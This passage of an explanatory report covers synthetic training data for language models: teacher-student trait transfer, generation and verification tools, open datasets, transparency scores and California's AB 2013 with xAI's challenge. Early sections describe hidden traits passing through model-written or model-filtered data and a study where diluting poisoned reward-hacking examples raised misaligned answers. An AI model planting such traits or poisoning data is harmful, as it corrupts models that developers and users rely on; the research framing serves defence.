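The effect was statistically detectable in every row, so transfer doesn't require a shared base model, but it was usually weak without one. The strongest transfers between different models also tended to require so much training that the student's general language ability got worse. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning, whereas Nief and colleagues had seen it only with LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model.

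Traits pass between model families more readily through ordinary text than through numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a case in which the model with the trait only scores existing pairs of better and worse responses. The score is how much a hidden prompt would strengthen the model's preference for the better response. Researchers keep the top-scoring pairs, and training on them passes the trait to different models, so a model that only filters a dataset can also influence what a student learns. The paper also presents a tool that recovered prompts expressing the hidden trait from the selected data, which suggests that inspection methods can improve.

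### Correct traces that do not suit the student

Transferring the skills that developers want also depends on how well the teacher and student match. Students often learned more from QwQ-32B than from the larger R1. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern within one model family. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 91.2 on their mathematics tests and Qwen3-8B scored 82.5, yet all five students learned more from the smaller model, by 2.8 to 7.8 points.

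One reason may be that unlikely tokens add more to the error that fine-tuning reduces. Each token of a trace adds its surprisal, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student assigns to it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7, while one with a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2. If a correct trace contains many unlikely tokens, much of the training goes into copying unfamiliar steps or wording, which may make the student worse at things it could already do.

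In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested synthetic data made without tasks or answers. They had four models write text with no prompt and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 5 million tokens at a time. The student gained most from its own text and second most from that of Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained differently, helped less. Text from Llama-3.2-1B helped least and often lowered scores, including in mathematics and code. A Llama student gained no more from Qwen's text than from its own, so Qwen's text was not simply better.

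Average surprisal did not explain the ranking. In one comparison, the Qwen student's average surprisal was about the same on its own text and Llama's (9.10 and 9.01 per token), but only its own text improved its reasoning. Alemohammad and colleagues suspect that text from a related model changes the student's parameters in ways that build on what it has already learned, though they did not measure this. Their students were very small, some of the gains faded with further training, and unprompted text is very different from checked reasoning traces.

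*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a test for verified traces. The student reads part of a correct solution and writes several continuations. The share of continuations that succeed measures how well the student can use that solution. A student that still fails after reading most of the solution may lack a skill that the remaining steps require, in which case it would do better with a different solution to the same problem.

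*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that stronger teachers can be the better choice despite a mismatch, largely because they supply more training data. It recommends first checking that distillation improves the student at all, then preferring the stronger teacher if the candidates differ substantially.

### Why it matters which model wrote the data

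Inspecting a dataset may therefore not reveal everything a model will learn from it. The effect of an example can depend on the rest of the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating in which the prompt told it to care only about passing the grading script. Under that prompt, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the mix, the rate rose to 16%. They attribute the rise to the clean examples leading the model to associate the bad behavior with the special prompt instead of with the task.

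Someone who reuses a dataset cannot reliably tell from the text alone which model wrote it. A useful record would name the exact version of the teacher, its base model and system prompt, and any model that filtered the data. The user could then test the teacher for unwanted traits, check how closely it is related to the student, and find the affected data if someone later discovers a fault in the teacher. Choosing a teacher would still involve a trade-off, because a model closely related to the student often teaches it best but is also the most likely to pass on hidden traits. Testing a teacher for a trait can also fail to show how much of it the student will pick up. Tang and colleagues found that equally biased teachers passed on a preference to different degrees, depending on where it had appeared in their own training documents.

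The evidence for hidden transfer comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers deliberately gave models the traits, usually small open models, and drew the data from a single teacher. We don't know how much would transfer through a large mixture of data from several teachers.

The closest documented case in a commercial product involved an easily visible habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of filling metaphors with goblins and gremlins to a training reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which favored such metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written responses for supervised fine-tuning helped reinforce it. The company found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which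 had started training before anyone identified the cause.

OpenAI could search its data for "goblin" because employees and users had noticed the word. Someone looking for an unknown trait in a list of numbers has no such word to search for. But if they know which model wrote the list, they can at least question that model.

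## Open-source tools and published datasets

Free software now covers each step of making training data, so teams can generate their own and know which model wrote every line. Generation frameworks send prompts to models and store the responses, and verifier and environment libraries grade them. Open-R1 and a few similar projects connect these tools and add training scripts.

### Generating the data

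Generation frameworks send questions to a model and save its answers. A short script is enough for a hundred questions, but in a run of a hundred thousand, some requests fail, some answers arrive in the wrong format, and a crash can waste a day of paid computation. The frameworks handle these problems. OpenThoughts used Curator, from the company Bespoke Labs. Distilabel comes from Argilla, which Hugging Face bought in 2024, and Red Hat's SDG Hub lets users assemble a pipeline from ready-made blocks. All three have the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use.

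The chipmaker NVIDIA's framework, NeMo Data Designer, treats a dataset as a table. The developer describes each column, and the program fills in the rows. NVIDIA's *How to Build License-Compliant Synthetic Data Pipelines for AI Model Distillation*, a tutorial for version 0.4.0, uses it to write questions and answers about invented products:

1. The program randomly picks a product category, a price and the first letter of the product's name.
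2. A model uses these values to describe a product, then writes a question about it and an answer.
3. A judge model scores the answer for accuracy and completeness.

The random choices keep the model from writing about the same few products. The 25 categories and 26 letters give 650 combinations, and varying the price gives more. For reasoning data, the columns could hold a topic, a seed problem and a type of change.

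In about half the rows, the tutorial hides the product description from the model and tells it to make up an answer, which gives the judge errors to find. In the example shown, the model invented the materials of a sweater. The judge flagged this but still rated the answer "partially accurate", so a filter that removed only answers rated inaccurate would have kept it. For simplicity, NVIDIA used the same model to write and judge the answers.

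Data Designer also works at very large scale. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's October report on two open models, describes using it to produce about 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages. For the twelve main languages, a model translated English documents and scored each translation from 0 to 100. It rewrote those that scored below 75, and NVIDIA kept a rewritten translation only if it passed a second check. Translation took 0.335 GPU-hours per million English tokens. At that rate, translating the 1.36 trillion input tokens for the twelve languages in their native scripts would take about 455,000 GPU-hours, but a team with 10 million tokens would need about three.

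### Checking the answers

Prime Intellect built its library Genesys to grade R1's answers for SYNTHETIC-1. A user supplies a dataset in the library's format and chooses or writes a verifier for each task. Genesys can run programs in containers, send answers to judge models, and handle many checks at once.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) explains how the company selected answers for supervised fine-tuning:

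| Task | Tasks in the set | Check | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 777,000 | A program compares final answers | A match |
| Contest programming | 144,000 | Tests in a container | 90% of tests |
| Changes to real software | 70,000 | A judge compares the result with the programmer's version | 90 out of 100 |
| Science and technology questions | 313,000 | A judge compares the answer with the most upvoted forum reply | 90 out of 100 |
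| Predicting a program's output | 61,000 | A program compares the text | An exact match |

About 900,000 of 2 million responses passed. Some of these are wrong, because a program can fail one test in ten and still be accepted. The judge for software changes may also reject a good solution that differs from the programmer's. A team that reuses the data for RLVR would probably want to require programs to pass every test.

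Prime Intellect's later library for agents, verifiers, packages an environment with its tasks and reward functions. The company's Environments Hub, which opened in August 2025, lets people publish and download these packages. NVIDIA's comparable library is NeMo Gym. NVIDIA (2026) says in the documentation for Nemotron 3 Ultra, its largest open model, that the library includes the environments and datasets from that model's reinforcement learning.

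### Open-R1 and upkeep

Open-R1 combines the parts in one project, with separate scripts for generating data with distilabel, supervised fine-tuning, and training with DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning algorithm. It also includes graders for programming contests and a way to filter problems by pass rate. Its example settings are for one machine with eight H100 processors, which a small team can rent.

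Hugging Face planned its Open-R1 replication in three steps: reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models, then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, then the full sequence from base model to reasoning model. Only the first step is marked complete, and the latest news item is from May 26, 2025. The installation instructions specify a version of the model-serving software from about the same time. Open-R1 is still useful as a worked example, but a new project would probably need to update it.

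NVIDIA's tools have been used more recently. The company generated data with Data Designer for the models it released in October 2026, and it published new recipes for its training and inference libraries in September. A team that uses these tools relies on NVIDIA to maintain them, although the open licenses would allow others to take over.

### A minimal pipeline

The following example is an illustration for mathematics.

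1. **Seed file.** The team collects 2,000 problems with known answers, one per line.
2. **New problems.** For each seed, Data Designer picks three types of change, such as adding a condition or reversing the question. A model writes the 6,000 new problems, for a total of 8,000.
3. **Traces.** A teacher answers each problem four times, which gives 32,000 traces.
4. **Checks.** Genesys compares the answers to the seed problems with the known answers. The new problems have no known answers, so the team keeps one only if at least three of the four traces agree, and discards any trace that disagrees.
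5. **Cleaning.** A script removes near-copies, unfinished traces and anything that overlaps with the benchmarks.
6. **Training file.** Each line holds a problem and a trace, along with the seed, the exact teacher version, the prompt and the verifier's result. Rejected traces go into a separate file.

If the traces are as long as those in OpenThoughts3, the teacher writes

32,000 × 11,600 ≈ 371 million tokens.

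At OpenThoughts' computing cost of $3.20 per million tokens, that comes to about $1,190. If 60% of the traces are kept, the team has 19,200 examples to use with Open-R1's fine-tuning script.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a teacher model can make the same mistake several times. The team should solve a sample of the new problems by hand before paying for the full run. For RLVR, the team would save each problem with its answer instead of the traces, and run the student model on each problem to estimate the pass rate.

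### The main releases

A team can also skip generation and download a finished dataset. NVIDIA's *Build Custom Reasoning Models with Advanced, Open Post-Training Datasets* describes one of the largest, Llama-Nemotron, which has about 30 million samples. Its math portion has nearly 20 million solutions to about a million problems, mostly from the Art of Problem Solving forums. NVIDIA kept a solution if its answer matched the one in the forum discussion or, if the discussion had none, the majority answer. For code with reasoning traces, NVIDIA checked only that the program was complete and had valid syntax.

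*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, September 2026) describes a much smaller dataset of proofs, built from 15,879 hard problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote several proofs for each problem and revised those not judged fully solved up to three times, using feedback from a verifier. The verifier scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and another check assessed whether such judgments were reliable. The final 414,890 examples consist of 58,543 first attempts, 67,971 revisions, 236,360 gradings and 52,016 checks of gradings, so more than half are for training a model to judge proofs.

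| Dataset | Size | Teacher | Verifier | License | Prompts and code | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math-220k (2025) | 220,000 traces | DeepSeek-R1 | Answer matching, with a judge for some | Apache 2.0 | Public | Some included |
| SYNTHETIC-1 (2025) | 2 million responses | DeepSeek-R1 | Answer matching, tests and judges | None named in the release post | Code public | Included |
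| Llama-Nemotron (2025) | 30 million samples | Mostly Qwen2.5 models | Answers or votes in mathematics, syntax in code | Mostly CC BY 4.0 | Code public | Removed |
| Olmo 3 reasoning SFT data (2025) | About 2.3 million examples | Mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Differs by source | ODC-BY | Public | In a separate preference set |
| Nemotron-Math-Proofs-v3 (2026) | 414,890 examples | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Models grade proofs and check the grades | CC BY 4.0 | Public | Some, with their grades |

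CC BY and ODC-BY both allow commercial use if the user credits the source. In July 2025, Prime Intellect followed SYNTHETIC-1 with SYNTHETIC-2, which has four million traces and uses a later version of R1 as its main teacher.

Rejected answers are useful because they let another team test the verifier or change the passing score. If a publisher removes them, nobody else can find out how many were correct. Prime Intellect also used rejected answers to make about 11,500 pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected response to the same task, to train a model to prefer the better one.

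Moshkov and colleagues used the proof data to train one of three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Together, the three versions scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the cutoff for gold. The system's own verifier and a separate panel of models both estimated the score at about 32, because they gave two proofs more credit than the official graders, who gave them one point each. Models also graded the proofs in the training data, so some of those grades are probably too generous.

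*MMFineReason* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) released 1.8 million image-based problems with reasoning traces from a large Qwen model. Each problem comes with a smaller model's pass rate over four attempts. Training on only the 123,000 problems (7%) that the smaller model never solved gave results close to training on the full set. Other teams can use the pass rates to choose a different level of difficulty without running the smaller model again.

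### What another group can reproduce

Developers use the word "open" for three degrees of release. With open weights, anyone can download a model, run it, modify it and, if the license permits, use its outputs to train other models. DeepSeek released R1 this way but did not release its 800,000 training samples. Other groups could use R1 to make their own versions of the distilled models, but they could not inspect R1's training data or repeat its training.

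Open data lets others inspect the examples and retrain a student model on them. Outsiders could look for test questions in Olmo 3's training data because Ai2, the nonprofit that develops the models, had published it. But a finished dataset doesn't show how to make a similar one for law or chemistry, or what would change with a different teacher model.

An open pipeline adds the code and prompts to the published data, so another group can replace one part and run the rest again. OpenThoughts did this itself when it compared R1 with QwQ-32B as teachers. Even with the same code, the teacher will write different answers on a second run. The group also needs the same version of the teacher, which a company may withdraw if it offers the model only as an online service.

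Many releases are only partly open. NVIDIA says it has published "major portions" of Nemotron 3 Ultra's fine-tuning data, together with the training recipe. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), lists the released datasets for code, law and other subjects. Other groups can reuse this material but cannot repeat the training exactly without the missing data.

Computing power is another limit. Moshkov and colleagues released both their specialized models, the data and the training code. Their supervised fine-tuning ran on 512 GB200 processors, and their reinforcement learning ran on 1,088 processors across 272 machines. A small team could use the proofs to train a smaller model, but few groups could repeat the original experiment.

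Benchmark scores can vary even for the same model. Hugging Face measured DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model at 50.8% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 55.5%. Hugging Face attributes such gaps to the number of answers sampled per problem. A replication that scores a few points below the original's reported result may therefore be just as good.

### Comparing the datasets

Dataset publishers usually report their own model's scores, which depend on the base model and training settings as well as the data. Zhao and colleagues tested public mathematics datasets with a common procedure in *More Data or Better Data?*. They trained a small model on data they had already validated, then trained it again with the dataset being tested as 20% of the mixture. The table shows the scores on MATH.

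| Dataset | Type | Without it | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math-220k | R1's traces | 43.2 | 52.2 | +9.0 |
| LIMO | Small, carefully selected | 55.2 | 54.9 | −0.3 |
| s1K | Small, carefully selected | 55.2 | 54.5 | −0.7 |
| opc-fineweb-math-corpus | Web pages | 33.0 | 32.9 | −0.1 |
| IndustryCorpus2, mathematics | Web pages | 40.4 | 36.7 | −3.7 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that traces from a strong reasoning model help most, especially in large numbers. The result for OpenR1-Math is impressive, but the comparison is uneven because starting scores range from 33 to 55, and the small datasets had to improve a much better model. The researchers also used two base models and ran no significance tests, so changes of less than a point mean little. OpenR1-Math lowered scores on both coding benchmarks by about three points, which a team would miss if it tested only mathematics.

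*OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is a larger comparison with more than 120 datasets and 600 training runs. It fine-tunes the same three base models on one dataset at a time and tests them on 22 benchmarks. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a collection assembled from 19 direct sources, came first in mathematics for two of the models. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by 37.7 points to 77.4, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 58.5 points to 74.5. Longer responses were associated with better results in mathematics and science, but shorter ones tended to do better in code. Because the datasets differ in size as well as quality, the ranking helps in choosing a dataset to download but doesn't show which method works best for a given number of examples.

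The project also traced the origins of 70 leading datasets and found a network of 411 connected datasets. MATH alone contributed to 16 others. Combining several popular datasets may therefore add many duplicate problems and little new material.

Test questions can spread in the same way. The reinforcement learning dataset Big-Math-RL-Verified draws on the benchmark Omni-MATH, and another such dataset, DeepCoder-Preview, contains LiveCodeBench v5. *OpenDataArena* uses both benchmarks for its rankings, so a dataset built from either of these training datasets could rank too high.

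*Nemotron-Math* (2025) compared two datasets on the same 50,000 problems, with 264,000 examples from each, to separate the effect of the traces from that of the problems. Training on the newer traces, or on an equal mixture of both, produced a better student than training on the older traces alone. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) used the *OpenDataArena* results to build a set of 460,000 mathematics examples, selected for difficulty and checked by a verifier. It reports better results with this set than with a competing dataset more than twice as large.

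Most published reinforcement learning recipes train on mixtures of datasets, which hides what each one contributes. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) trained five add-ons for the same model, each on a single dataset. A dataset's subject does not fully predict what a model will learn from it. The add-on trained only on questions about PDF documents improved the model's score on an office automation benchmark by 8.0 points, partly because the model read the benchmark's spreadsheets more often.

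### Which models write the data

Most of the teacher models in the table of releases are Chinese. Voronoi's *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023* (2026) counted the rows in 27 widely used open datasets by the country of the model that generated them. American models, mostly OpenAI's, generated 82% of the rows in the 2023 datasets. Chinese models, led by DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, generated 98% of the rows in the 2025 datasets.

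The 2025 figure covers only 11 datasets, and one of them, from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, is so large that it largely determines the result. Without it, the Chinese share is 88%. If *w* is this dataset's share of all the rows and *c* the Chinese share within it, then

0.98 = *wc* + 0.88(1 − *w*).

Since *c* can't exceed 1, *w* must be at least 0.10 / 0.12, or about 83%. Counting datasets instead of rows gives 9 out of 11, or 82%. The Chinese lead is clear by any of these measures, but the 98% figure mostly reflects one release.

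Rows are also a poor measure of how much a model contributed, because a short solution and a 10,000-token trace each count as one row. NVIDIA lists the source of each sample in Llama-Nemotron, and about 98% came from Qwen and DeepSeek models. It attributes 64% of the samples to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an ordinary mathematics model that writes fairly short solutions, and only 4% to R1, so R1's share of the text is probably much larger than 4%. The attribution isn't exact either. NVIDIA attributes every mathematics sample to that one Qwen model, but also mentions R1 and QwQ-32B in its description of the mathematics pipeline. Voronoi describes its bars as order-of-magnitude estimates.

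Quality and visible reasoning traces explain much of the preference for Chinese teacher models, but licenses matter too. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license and explicitly allowed people to train other models on its outputs. QwQ-32B has the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 license. OpenAI's terms forbid using output from its commercial models to develop competing models. Meta allows training on the output of its recent Llama models, but developers who distribute the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama".

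Some Qwen models have their own conditions. The license for Qwen2.5-72B, for example, requires developers who distribute a model trained on its outputs to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". The second phrase appears in NVIDIA's description of Nemotron 3 Nano. A team that uses several teacher models has to satisfy the terms of each, which is another reason to record which model wrote each example. Data Designer can help teams comply, since one setting in the tutorial restricts requests to models whose terms permit training on their outputs.

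A dataset's license alone does not determine how the data may be used, because a publisher can't give away rights that belong to someone else. A CC BY label on a set of traces does not remove restrictions set by the teacher model's developer or by the people who wrote the original problems.

American developers have also released models with permissive licenses. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, and NVIDIA describes using it to write step-by-step solutions in mathematics, code and science. In the comparison of eleven teachers, however, the model was a poor match for both Qwen and Llama students, so a team that chooses it for its license should first test it on a small sample.

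## What laboratories publish about their data, and what the law requires

Ai2 and NVIDIA released their datasets by choice. Most companies with leading models publish only a description of their training data, ranging from one sentence to many pages. California has required a public summary since January 2026, and the European Union has a similar rule.

### How the companies score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each representing one piece of information that a company could disclose about its flagship model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The December 2025 edition is the third and most recent.

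A company earns one indicator by naming its five largest sources of synthetic data, and a second by giving the main purpose of each. A third indicator, replicability, requires a description of the training data detailed enough for outsiders to reproduce the data. A fourth covers the models from which the company derived its own, such as a teacher model used for distillation.

The paper reports results by topic, and the table converts them into points. The four indicators fall under the three topics shown.

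| Company | Total (of 100) | How it acquired data (of 12) | Properties of the data (of 5) | Information about the model (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
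| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some individual answers follow from these totals. IBM earned every point for data acquisition, so it met both synthetic-data indicators. AI21 Labs missed one point, which must be the one for disclosing sources of licensed data, since only IBM did that. AI21 therefore met both synthetic-data indicators too. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met neither, and OpenAI met at most one. For the other seven companies, the totals don't show which of the two they met.

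IBM also met the replicability indicator, and Writer may have. The other eleven companies did not. Eight of those eleven scored no points for data properties, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta scored one point each for stating the size of their data. Seven companies disclosed which models theirs were derived from, but Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI did not.

The fall in the average overstates how much the companies changed. Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators, made others stricter and kept only nine as they were. They also scored a different group of companies. Still, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it used for training, but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that seven of the nine companies scored in both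 years lost points, and that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

The Index also leaves out two of the most open developers. NVIDIA declined to take part, and the researchers do not score nonprofits such as Ai2. The average therefore covers only commercial developers of prominent models.

No company disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate its model. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost. IBM said its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data.

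### What the technical reports contain

A company usually describes its data in the report or "system card" that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's card for o3 (2025) lists public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 (2025) has a similar list that includes data generated inside the company. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) lists AI-generated synthetic data as one of several categories. None of the three lists specifies how much data was generated, which model wrote it or how the company checked it.

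Laboratories sometimes disclose more about their data when something goes wrong. OpenAI's account of the goblin metaphors confirmed that the company reuses model-written responses for supervised fine-tuning, which its system cards do not state.

Reports from the large Chinese developers are much more specific. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 gives the exact number of reinforcement-learning tasks of each type, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 explains how its tool simulator works. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 (2025) describes how the company made the starting examples for its reasoning training. An older Qwen model removed questions whose answers were hard to verify or that it could answer without reasoning. QwQ-32B then wrote several answers to each remaining question, and filters removed answers that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed. The next stage used only 3,995 questions with verifiers.

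None of these companies published the data itself. A competitor can learn from the reports that a method worked and roughly how large the dataset was, so it can avoid testing some approaches that fail. It still has to write the prompts, build the environments and find the right settings.

The Index barely reflects this difference. DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned 2 of the 12 points for data acquisition, fewer than Anthropic or Google. Most of those indicators concern where data came from, whom the company paid and what it told its users. The Chinese reports describe methods openly but give little information on these matters. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored far higher than the three American companies, however, on the indicators for the model itself, which include its architecture.

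Apart from competition, companies have a legal reason to be vague about their sources. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to admit what a model was trained on. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one of them. OpenThoughts could say openly that its chemistry questions came mostly from textbooks under full copyright, but a company with billions in revenue that said the same would be giving evidence to potential plaintiffs. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a laboratory's silence is meant to protect a valuable method and how much is meant to avoid lawsuits.

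Business customers can give companies a reason to disclose more. Writer, IBM and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers, sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the legal risk when they build a model into their own products and so have more use for a list of data sources than consumers do. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored 39, so the type of customer does not fully explain the differences in scores. Wan and colleagues conclude that these differences mostly reflect each company's own choices.

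### DeepSeek-R1: a published method with private data

DeepSeek has published a detailed description of how it trained R1, but the description isn't enough to reproduce the work. Its first paper, in January 2025, described the four training steps. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025, to which DeepSeek had added details in response to the reviewers' comments, including more about the training data. This version includes some example prompts and gives the number of reinforcement learning questions by subject: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and engineering, 15,000 in logic and 66,000 on general matters.

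DeepSeek disclosed how many questions of each kind it used to train R1 but released only samples of the data, so a team trying to repeat the training would not know which questions to use. R1 therefore earned a point in the Index for the size of its dataset but none for replicability.

The public weights made up for much of this, since other groups could use R1 to generate new examples. A company that publishes a similar paper but offers its model only through an online service and hides the reasoning traces shares much less.

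### What makes information a trade secret

The law protects some of what the laboratories withhold. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing discussed below, sets out the test, which is nearly the same under California and federal law. Information is a trade secret if

1. it is valuable because others do not know it, and
2. its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

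Owners do not have to register a trade secret, and the protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. Much of a data pipeline could qualify, including the prompts, the filter settings, the proportions of the final mixture and the results of failed experiments. A new combination of public information can also be a trade secret, according to a decision that xAI cites. OpenThoughts' recipe, for example, combines public questions, a public teacher model and simple filters. A company that had found it through the same long series of experiments could have kept it as a trade secret, but OpenThoughts published it, so anyone may use it.

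To show that it meets the second condition, xAI says that its employees sign confidentiality terms, can open a dataset only if they need it, and lose access when the project no longer requires it. The company says it also simulates break-ins.

Trade-secret protection is narrower than a patent's. It covers wrongs such as theft or an employee's breach of confidence, but federal and California law both allow a competitor to work out the same information independently or by studying a product it obtained lawfully. A laboratory that found through its own experiments that QwQ-32B was the best teacher would not be liable to a competitor that had found it first. The law also cannot make information secret again after a leak, such as the breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to laboratories.

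### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), signed in September 2024, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers that make a generative AI system available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, including free ones. It exempts systems used only for security, aircraft operation or national defense. It has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

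The summary must address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from a court order. The right-hand column below gives illustrative answers that a company might post if it had built a private dataset the way OpenThoughts built OpenThoughts3.

| Topic | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Online forums, public question collections and textbooks |
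| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They teach step-by-step reasoning |
| 3. Number of data points, in general ranges | 1 to 2 million |
| 4. Types of data points | Questions with worked answers |
| 5. Whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | Yes |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them | No |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Possibly, in forum posts |
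| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No |
| 9. Whether the developer cleaned or changed them, and why | Yes, to remove duplicates and easy questions |
| 10. When the data was collected | 2025 |
| 11. When the developer first used them | 2025 |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data generation | Yes |

This summary would reveal that a model had written some of the data, but not which model was the teacher, that each question had sixteen answers, or that long responses were found to identify good questions. The answers on sources and copyright reveal the most, and they would interest copyright holders such as textbook publishers at least as much as competitors.

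The twelfth topic is among the least demanding, since developers can apparently just answer "yes". The statute allows them to explain what the synthetic data was for but does not require it. It also defines synthetic data generation narrowly, as making artificial data from seed data that shares some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. Rewriting old problems fits this definition, but a program that makes Sudoku puzzles from random numbers and an agent that builds an environment from the name of a category arguably do not, because they have no seed data.

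The companies' actual postings are about as general as the illustration. Popular AI reports that OpenAI describes the data for all its systems together, in broad categories that include synthetic data, public material, data from partnerships, and information from users and human trainers. OpenAI also says it began collecting data in about 2018. xAI's posting similarly lists public internet data and material from third parties. In its court filing, xAI called the posting a "high-level, limited disclosure that does not reveal its trade secrets". CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a policy group that supports the law, lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working to comply.

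Nobody yet knows whether such postings satisfy AB 2013, which contains no penalties of its own. Popular AI cites a legislative analysis that identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance.

### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), said that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case went on. To get one, a company must show, among other things, that it is likely to win in the end.

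xAI made three arguments. The first relies on the Fifth Amendment, under which the government must pay for private property that it takes. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property in this sense. A secret is worth something only while its owner can keep others out, so, xAI argued, a law that forces publication takes the property. The company claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their size, and its methods of cleaning and refining them. It gave the example of legal data. Every developer would think of the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious collection could gain an advantage, and its rivals would copy it as soon as they knew.

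The example supports secrecy about sources better than secrecy about size. A rival that learned the name of an overlooked archive could download it the same day, but it could do little with the knowledge that xAI had between one and ten million examples of something. The filing also contains little about generated data, for which the source is often just another model.

xAI's second argument was that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak. US courts judge such laws by standards of different strictness. The most lenient, named after the 1985 *Zauderer* case, applies to factual and uncontroversial statements about a product. An intermediate standard, from the *Central Hudson* case, requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. xAI wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, which most laws fail. It said consumers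 care how a model performs and only competitors would study its datasets.

The third argument was that the statute is vague. It doesn't define "dataset" or specify how general a "high-level summary" may be, so a developer might disclose more than the law requires, to be safe.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown what was distinctive about its own, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). The company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to the order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI must describe its secrets well enough to prove that they exist, but courts can hear such evidence in private. xAI's own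 filing mentions an order that protected training data in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

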